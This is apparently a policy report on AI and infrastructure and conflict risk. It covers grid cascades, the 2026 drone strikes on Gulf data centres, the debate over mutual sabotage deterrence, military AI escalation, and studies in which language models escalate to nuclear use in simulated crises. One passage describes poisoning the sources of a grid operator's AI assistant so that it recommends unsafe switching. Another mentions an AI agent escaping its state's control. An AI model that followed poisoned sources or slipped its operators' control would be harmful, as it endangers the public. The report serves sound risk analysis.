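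GovAI concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around that scenario. Before an AI system could let unskilled people carry out such an attack, it would probably create worse dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to do it, and fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside open conflict. GovAI thinks attacks causing about $10 billion in damage are easier and could be more useful as warning thresholds. This is a sensible argument about when an AI company should act, but a utility still has to prepare for the larger attack, whoever carries it out.

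The likelihood of such an attack is the hardest part to estimate. A $100 billion loss amounts to an expected $1 billion a year if it happens once a century, and $100 million if it happens once in a thousand years. There is no record of such attacks to show which rate is more accurate. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, suggest borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bombing in Atlanta, described in enough detail to include the street corner and the wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write equally detailed scenarios of AI disasters and a separate team of underwriters estimate their probability and cost. The resulting probabilities would still be judgements, but others could see which assumptions they rested on.

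### What AI changes at each step

AI has changed how a cascade might begin. Large blocks of data centres have disconnected from the Virginia grid, though operators contained each loss. Hackers have used AI-written scripts to probe industrial controllers without causing a confirmed blackout. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior American energy official, told McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, that expanding the grid for AI gives adversaries more to attack. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that a state that has broken into another country's systems could cause an outage by accident if it lost control of an AI agent there. Nobody has reported such a case. AI can also prevent the first failure. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* explains that better forecasts of demand spikes let operators schedule reserves before the grid comes under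 strain.

Once a cascade is moving through the grid, speed matters most. The simulated control centre in the Polish study acted once a minute, but the Iberian grid collapsed in less than 30 seconds. To stop a collapse that fast, operators will have to let machines act without their approval. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that attackers can fool AI tools of this kind by altering measurements so slightly that they still look genuine.

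AI that only gives advice carries a different risk. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, maintenance records and suppliers' notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays the repair. The scenario is realistic but hypothetical, and its likelihood depends on how much authority utilities give such assistants. Requiring a person's approval helps less than it seems to if that person has seconds to decide and no other source of information.

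Power failures reach other sectors mainly through physical dependencies, and AI has done little to change those so far. Thapa and colleagues argue that shared models, shared software and automated systems acting in unison could add new routes for failure that a map of cables and pipes would not show. AI could also create a mutual dependence like the one in Buldyrev's model. If grid operators came to need AI services running in distant data centres, the grid and the data centres would depend on each other. The data centres' own generators would weaken that loop, as would operators who can still work without AI. Utilities do not generally run their grids this way today, so the loop remains a possibility to avoid.

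During a blackout, AI could help engineers decide which lines and power stations to reconnect first, but attackers could also use it to delay recovery. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios he worries that AI-assisted attackers could disable backup systems as well as cut the power. The public can also slow recovery unintentionally. *Human Initiated Cascading Failures in Societal Infrastructures* describes how sudden changes in people's behaviour can spread a failure from one system to another, as when so many people use their phones at once that they overload a network that still has power. An AI tool for restoring the grid would have to work despite that congestion, or run on control-room equipment that needs no outside connection.

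## Data centres as military targets

Blackouts can shut down data centres unintentionally, and in 2026 armed forces also began to attack them deliberately. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit buildings in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes this as the first documented military operation to target commercial data centres.

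### How civilian computing becomes a target

Armed forces need computing power to store intelligence, combine data from sensors and run AI, and only a few commercial companies can supply enough of it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield system on a public cloud and that Amazon hosts Maven, an American system that supports targeting. It also reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth $9 billion. An enemy therefore has a military reason to attack companies that also serve banks and shops.

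Economic dependence on AI gives attackers another reason to target data centres. Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, argues that AI has become so important to the United States and the Gulf states that Iran can do them serious economic damage by striking these sites with cheap drones.

Scholars use the word *entanglement* when civilian and military functions, or nuclear and conventional ones, share the same systems. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, developed the idea for nuclear forces. In a 2018 article, he pointed out that some satellites that warn of nuclear missiles also help armies fight conventional wars. A state might attack such a satellite solely to win a conventional battle, but its opponent would lose part of its nuclear warning system and might conclude that a nuclear strike was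 coming.

Lawfare applies the word "entanglement" to technology companies whose civilian equipment becomes tied to military operations, "whether accurately or not". The qualification matters because an enemy may attack a data centre that it only suspects of military work. Entanglement combines a dependency with a risk of escalation. If a bank and an army depend on the same data centre, an attack meant for the army also hits the bank, perhaps in a country that is not at war.

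### The Gulf strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On 1 March, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A drone that came down nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain, according to Amazon's account in Fortune (2026), though others blame falling debris. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that fires broke out at the UAE sites and that fighting them did further damage. By the next morning, taxi payments, food delivery and mobile banking had stopped working for millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, according to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*.

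Cloud companies plan for accidents by keeping copies of data in separate groups of buildings, which Amazon calls zones. This protects customers when zones fail independently, but not when an enemy attacks several at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the normal safeguards failed because the strikes damaged several sites simultaneously.

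Amazon later told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, according to a notice copied in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs in both countries to take several months, as Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported.

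Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the strikes aimed "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. RUSI researchers think Iran very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings. They suggest Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, send a message to everyone who supports American forces, and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. No public evidence shows that the strikes hindered any army.

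Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* reports that on 11 March the Guards announced plans to attack 29 offices and data centres of seven American companies, and on 31 March they threatened 18 firms. The firms named included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia and the aircraft maker Boeing. Iran then threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion AI data centre in the UAE. It did not carry out these threats that spring, but in July it attacked sites in Bahrain that Amazon uses. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon* reports that the conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes at two sites between 18 and 24 July, and that satellite images confirmed damage but did not show how much. This time Iran said it attacked because Amazon supplies cloud computing to American military intelligence.

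Like Iran, the United States and Israel attacked data centres, hitting some in Tehran that had links to the Revolutionary Guards, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, which cites Bloomberg.

Kalra and colleagues had expected cheap energy to draw AI companies to the Gulf. The companies must now weigh that advantage against the risk of building within range of Iranian drones. Goldman reports that insurance for data centres has become much more expensive, and that some insurers will not cover certain risks. The Gulf states have pledged more than $2 trillion in AI-related investment with the United States, on condition that they give up equivalent Chinese technology. The deals brought them closer to Washington and made their data centres more attractive targets for Iran.

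### When the law of war allows an attack

According to Just Security, a data centre is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and destroying or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The particular building must serve the armed forces, or be expected with near certainty to do so, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not by itself make its data centres lawful targets. Attackers who are in doubt must treat a data centre as civilian, and cannot lawfully bomb it to find out what it does, as Iran said it was doing in March.

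American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorises an exception. Armed forces have a reason to run AI close to the fighting, because signals take time to travel, but nobody has shown that they used the data centres Iran struck. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings had no military use, but that the public evidence is too thin for a final judgement. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) goes further, calling the Iranian attacks likely war crimes.

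An attack on a lawful target must still be proportionate, meaning the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Governments disagree about how to apply this rule to a building with both military and civilian servers. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as one military target if its parts cannot be attacked separately, so they do not count the loss of the civilian servers inside as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count it. The legality of many attacks would depend on which view applies, because a drone that sets fire to a building cannot limit the damage to the military servers.

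Both sides agree that inconvenience alone does not count. Losing access to a banking app therefore carries legal weight only if it leads to physical harm, such as people going hungry. This standard excludes much of what the March strikes did to people in Dubai.

Backups complicate the judgement further, because an attacker gains less by destroying one building if the military has copies of its data elsewhere, and so can justify less civilian harm. But cloud companies move work between buildings and do not publish where each customer's work runs, so an enemy can rarely tell what it would be hitting. Although the ability to move data protected Amazon's customers in March, it also gives an enemy more places to suspect. UNIDIR adds that military work may run in neutral states, which could tempt an enemy to attack far outside the war zone.

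Armed forces can reduce the danger by keeping their computing separate from civilian systems. South Korea built a dedicated military data centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon makes portable data centres for the Pentagon that can run separately from the company's civilian ones. But separation reduces capability, and Israel argues that commercial companies offer computing power that state-owned centres cannot match.

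### Chips, power, water, data and workers

A rival can weaken a country's AI without destroying a data centre. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how states build computing power and how their rivals could reduce it. Three of the model's five main inputs, accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI), electricity and cooling water, determine how much computing a country can do. The other two, data sets and skilled workers, determine whether it can also develop new frontier models.

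Growing demand for each input creates a shortage, which prompts investment, and new capacity arrives after a delay. If it arrives too late, growth stops. Since the delays differ between inputs, a country with plenty of chips can stall for lack of power.

Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that the Project Rainier site in Indiana has about 751 megawatts of power for the equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors, or roughly 1.6 kilowatts each. At that rate, cutting off 500 megawatts would idle the equivalent of about 314,000 processors without damaging any of them. The same attack would achieve much less against a country with spare power and too few chips, so an attacker would first have to find out which input was scarce.

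In the model, either rival can add to its own inputs or degrade the other's through military strikes, cyberattacks, economic pressure, diplomacy or information campaigns. An information campaign might stir up existing local opposition to a data centre or the power line that serves it. Such campaigns give states with little AI of their own a way to compete, because stirring up a planning dispute costs far less than building a data centre.

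Clancy and Naugle map the connections but do not measure them, so their model cannot show which lever would work best. It also assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power and that states compete over it, so it is not evidence that either will happen. It leaves out improvements in efficiency, which would let a country do more with the power it had left after an attack. The model is most useful as a checklist. Many of the risks it covers were still hypothetical when the researchers began in January 2026, but Iran carried out the first attacks on data centres two months later.

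### American plans for China's power grids

*Pentagon initiates creation of AI tools for automated cyberattacks*, a summary of a *Financial Times* report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes talks between the Pentagon and leading technology companies in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI that could find weaknesses in China's power grids and other utilities, so that American forces could disable them in a war. The main targets were power stations near data centres, because shutting them down could disable China's own AI. Former senior CIA officials said AI would allow much more scanning of sensitive networks than human specialists could do.

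The report is evidence of talks and intentions, not of a working tool. Finding a way into a power station is also easier than keeping a data centre without power. The grid can bring in electricity from other stations, and many data centres have generators, as the July 2026 events in Virginia showed. Most households and small businesses have no generators, so a short blackout could do more harm to civilians than to Chinese AI. A blackout that outlasted the generators' fuel would also stop the computing, but it would put much more pressure on hospitals and water supplies.

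Mapping a grid in peacetime also carries the danger that Acton described. Suppose Chinese engineers discover American software in a regional grid that supplies a data centre, a naval base and a command post for nuclear forces. They may be unable to tell which of the three interested the intruders, or whether the intruders planned to attack tomorrow or only if war broke out. Officials who assumed the worst could respond to preparations for a possible war as if it had already begun.

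### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The attacks in the Gulf took place during a war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that great powers will threaten to attack one another's AI projects even in peacetime, and that such threats could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, concerns *superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. They call their proposal *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. The argument runs as follows:

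1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival.
2. Rivals can see such a project while it is under way.
3. They can sabotage it secretly, through cyberattacks or with missiles.
4. A state that expects sabotage will not try to gain superintelligence alone.

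Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would threaten sabotage anyway. They want governments to make the threats more predictable, with clear steps from mild to severe sabotage, talks about which projects are unacceptable, and inspections.

The case for the third premise is fairly strong. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that AI data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, that most laboratories have poor security, and that a few powerful states could block the supply of the best chips. The Gulf strikes confirm that cheap drones can put large commercial data centres out of action for months. The strikes are weak evidence for the rest of the argument, because Iran was trying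 to inflict losses in a war, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A foreign government would also have to judge those steps from a distance. Inspections would help, but a rival would accept them only under threat, and without inspections nobody could tell when to carry out the threat. David Abecassis thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks.

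Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that a limit need not be exact to deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to find out what would trigger one. This is a good answer to the complaint that the limits are vague, but a weaker one to the complaint about visibility, because a government must still notice when a rival is getting close to a limit.

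**Attribution.** Nuclear deterrence relies on knowing who launched the missile. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that victims of AI sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on revenge, and that the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur might be.

But they also say that early and limited sabotage would show a rival which activities others will not accept. An anonymous attack does this badly, because the victim does not know whose limit it has crossed or whom to negotiate with, and might even blame the wrong country. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could make confident attribution impossible and could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between.

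A state could spread its computing over many sites or bury some of it to protect it from attack. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If sabotage removed 11% of a project's computing, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. Developers can also return to a saved version of a model after an attack, so sabotage may only delay a project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project takes time and money away from research, which slows the project even if nobody attacks.

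The Gulf strikes offer some support to each side. Most of Amazon's customers moved their work elsewhere, as critics of MAIM would predict. But a bank's records are much easier to move than a training run that needs hundreds of thousands of processors working together. Dispersal could also make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, leaving only the threat of missiles, the situation would be dangerously unstable.

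*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warns that a government with poor intelligence could attack too early. It adds that a state gains little by giving in, because stopping its own project leaves it about as badly off as losing the project to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the real aggression, and that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect gradual steps to give both sides time to negotiate.

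MIRI doubts that the steps would stay small. If sabotage can only delay a project, a determined rival may accept the delay, and the threat will have to extend to targets that have nothing to do with AI. Entanglement adds to this danger. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that a victim may see an attack on it as more hostile than the attacker intended. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the race itself creates much of the risk, but this does not show that threats of sabotage reduce that risk.

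Delaney assigns a probability to each part of the argument in a case where the United States leads and China feels threatened. The estimates are a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying them gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The figures are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising all three by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering them by ten gives 15%.

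Mueller and Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, have each proposed alternatives based on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should deter attacks by making its AI industry able to withstand them. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, under which states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals take alarm. Amazon has good reason to protect its buildings from Iranian drones, but the same protection around a frontier AI project could convince China that sabotage would soon be impossible.

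Delaney argues that supporters of MAIM should leave their laboratories somewhat open to foreign spies, so that rivals can see what is happening and have less reason to use missiles. Opponents, in Delaney's view, should protect data centres and promise severe retaliation. Delaney also suggests that supporters build data centres in remote places, away from other critical infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Remote sites would also help civilians in an ordinary war, provided that those sites did not also run civilian services such as banking.

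## Crisis escalation when armed forces use AI

If great powers threaten one another's AI projects, as in the MAIM proposal, one of them could misjudge a threat and start a war that nobody wanted. Armed forces that rely on AI could make similar misjudgements in any crisis.

A step in a conflict counts as escalation if it crosses a threshold that at least one side considers significant, according to the 2008 RAND definition that Kunertova (2026) adopts in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) notes that scholars usually distinguish three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a government means to intensify the conflict, inadvertent when it crosses a line it did not know the other side cared about, and accidental when it results from a malfunction or an unauthorised act.

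### From one domain to another

Suppose a state uses malicious code to cut the power to an enemy's radar station, and a nearby hospital loses power too. The enemy could respond with its own cyberattack, do nothing, or bomb the building where the hackers work. Some leaders judge an attack by its effects, so they consider a blackout that kills ten patients as serious as a bomb that kills ten people. Others judge it by the type of weapon used, and see cyber, conventional and nuclear weapons as separate categories.

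Research that Kunertova cites gives some support to the second view. Cyberattacks have sometimes restrained or even calmed a crisis, and an attack on a large drone is less likely to cause escalation than an attack on a crewed aircraft. But an attacker may expect a diplomatic protest because it judges the attack by the means used, while the victim judges it by the number of deaths and responds with missiles.

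Iran's drone attacks on data centres spread a military conflict to civilian computing. Force in answer to a cyberattack is still mostly a threat.

### How AI could worsen a crisis

According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI could do in seconds what used to take hours or days. A military can use the time it saves to think longer or to act sooner. Acting sooner gives its opponent less time to check a warning or send a message, and the opponent may decide to strike first. In one of Kunertova's less likely scenarios, autonomous weapons on both sides react to each other too fast for anyone to intervene.

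A commander reading a list of options from an AI system may not know what the system left out. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that such systems can produce unpredictable results in situations unlike their training data. This is a particular problem in war because military models are trained mostly on synthetic data or data from earlier conflicts.

**Misplaced trust.** People who rely too much on automation may miss a danger because no alarm sounded, or follow incorrect advice. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. Experiments have found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so a more reliable system can make its users less watchful.

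Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested future officers for automation bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. This is mildly reassuring, but fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, the survey took about 12 minutes, and nobody was in danger. The researchers concede they can't prove that military training made the difference.

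Rejecting a correct output from an automated system can be just as deadly as trusting a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

**Attacks on data and computing.** Kunertova's experts thought an enemy would most likely try to blind sensors, feed misleading information to AI systems, cut undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. They rated people as the most vulnerable part of military AI and computing power as the least. Iran's strikes on Amazon's buildings, four weeks before the study appeared, suggest that the experts may have underestimated the risk to computing. A commander whose screens go blank in a crisis may not know whether the system broke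 down or an enemy disabled it as the first step of an attack.

**Uncertainty over who acted.** A government can falsely blame its own attack on a malfunctioning machine, and a government whose machine did malfunction may be unable to prove it. Uncertainty can also restrain a conflict, because leaders find it harder to justify retaliating against a country they have not formally blamed, as with Iran after the July attacks on Minnesota's water systems.

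### AI in the war with Iran

American officials have said publicly that their forces use AI to sort information and that people choose the targets. A spokesman for US Central Command told Bloomberg that AI screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verifying it, but declined to name the tools. Cooper said in the March video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In April he told reporters that teams used AI every day, according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. But *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) lists more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days and mentions neither AI nor any targeting system.

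Press accounts give more detail, mostly from anonymous sources. The Bloomberg report *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cites people familiar with the campaign who said that the military used the Maven Smart System. This platform, built by Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources. The same people said that Anthropic's Claude ran on Maven and had become central to the operations.

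Manson reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites *The Washington Post* for the claim that AI helped make this possible. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes Maven's central role as an assumption. How much AI contributed is therefore unknown, although it probably sped up the work.

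A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though each could have received more attention than that, because planners had probably chosen many of them before the war and many teams worked at once. But Maven reduces the number of people involved, so fewer have a chance to notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting unit that needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

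On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media accounts that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so nobody outside the government can tell how much each factor contributed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such disasters often begin with unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error.

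Faster targeting did not end the war quickly. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

Leaders chose this war, and no public evidence shows that a machine's recommendation widened it. AI may have had an indirect effect by helping American forces hit more of Iran's command system. Cooper told Congress that more than 2,000 strikes on that system had caused "paralysis, and internal confusion", and described this as a success. The disruption may also have made it harder for Iran's leaders to restrain their own units or negotiate an end to the fighting.

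American forces have since come to depend more heavily on Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to a Pentagon official. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A fault in it could therefore now mislead many commands at once. The model inside it can also change. Around the time the war began, the Pentagon gave military contractors six months to stop working with Anthropic. By April it was considering OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

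### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In early 2026, reports circulated that AI models had used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, a figure from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time, and the side with the more aggressive action gained territory. An accident rule sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

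The 95% refers to two different results. In 20 of the 21 games both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, and in 20 games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one for the battlefield. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) puts the first result in its headline and quotes Payne on the second. The rates for individual models are lower:

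| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of strategic attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme actions to that level. No model made a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

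Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight when the scenario set a time limit. Payne warns that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The game's rules also rewarded bolder moves with territory, so a restrained player tended to lose and some of the escalation was good strategy.

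Earlier games raised similar concerns. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in games between invented nations, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

In later experiments, changes to the prompt had large effects on escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a prompt that asked models to reflect on de-escalation cut violent escalation by more than 80%. It also cut nuclear actions to zero, from an already low 0.08 per nation in each simulation. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of history and changed only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in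 English.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models gave about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers chose threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Each model answered every question five times, and the five answers were identical for only 43% of the escalation prompts.

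Gemini chose nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A player with a 1.9% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 26% of 16-turn games, far below the 64% to 86% that Payne observed. The two studies used different versions of some models, but Payne's deadlines, hostile opponents and scoring rules probably explain much of the gap.

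None of this evidence shows what a real commander would do. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation, and that AI will mainly influence how people think about it. Payne does not expect anyone to give a chatbot control of missiles, but he told Axios that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Seven of the nine nuclear states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

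The games are more useful as tests of that advice. They suggest that officials could get a different recommendation by changing the supplier, the wording or the language, or just by asking again. A model that is cautious in a calm exercise may be less cautious under a crisis deadline. Researchers still don't know whether officers follow aggressive advice, because the West Point experiment tested only target identification.

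### What the Atlantic Council's experts concluded

Kunertova's study, based on expert interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and future scenarios, is more reassuring. The researchers concluded that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, and does not by itself make nuclear use more or less likely. They expected governments to respond to the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, whether or not AI was involved.

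The workshop participants considered how to respond to an attack on the Baltic region by a large swarm of AI-guided drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, as first responses. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and weapons such as lasers came next. They judged that a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics would be the most escalatory option, and unacceptable over NATO territory.

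This is good evidence of what Western experts think NATO should do, but weaker evidence of what leaders would do during an attack or how Russia would respond. Kunertova notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drone attacks among those that could justify nuclear use.

Like critics of military AI, Kunertova writes that speed, opacity and physical infrastructure leave more room for error, misperception and miscalculation. AI may therefore make leaders more likely to cross the threshold for nuclear war by mistake, without lowering the threshold itself. This would fit Payne's games, in which two of the three full nuclear wars resulted from the accident rule.

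### How AI could steady a crisis

AI could also help leaders avoid such mistakes. NTI (2025), an American nuclear security organisation, lists greater confidence in warnings, more stable deterrence and new forms of cooperation among the possible benefits. These come from interviews with experts rather than from tests, and the experts also identified risks, including new routes to nuclear escalation.

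A hypothetical example shows how a second warning system could help leaders judge an alarm. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack on any given day, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1% of peaceful days. When it sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 9%, because peaceful days are far more common than attacks. If a second, independent system of the same quality also sounds, the chance rises to about 91%. If the second system stays silent, the chance falls to about 0.1%, giving leaders a good reason to wait.

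AI could make the second check quicker and cheaper, for example by comparing radar data with satellite images. But the system that checks an alarm must be independent of the one that raised it. If they share a model or data source, they may make the same mistake, so a second alarm adds little evidence that the first is real. A military that replaces several systems with one platform should therefore keep a separate way to check it.

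The time that AI saves could also make decisions safer. If a system sorts intelligence in seconds instead of hours, officers can spend those hours checking whether a building is still a military base or has become a school. In Iran, according to Feldstein, commanders used these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible and had very little time to review each one. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies do not build them.

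Training may help officers judge when to trust a machine, as the West Point results suggest. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question AI's recommendations. Kunertova wants NATO to teach its commanders about AI, rehearse backup ways of passing on information and agree in advance on what would count as escalation. Kunertova also recommends authorizing commanders in advance to respond when time is short. That could prevent paralysis, but it would also remove a pause in which someone might discover a false alarm.

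## Public trust and public consent

Public trust and consent link the social domain to the energy, cyber and military domains. In a blackout, cyberattack or war, officials may ask residents to leave a city or stay off the phone network, and people who distrust the officials may ignore them. AI companies also need public consent, because residents can vote against the data centres that AI runs on.

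AI could damage trust by persuading people of false claims or by exposing them to large numbers of forged videos. Researchers have measured the effect of persuasion much more carefully than the effect of forged videos.

### How far AI can change opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

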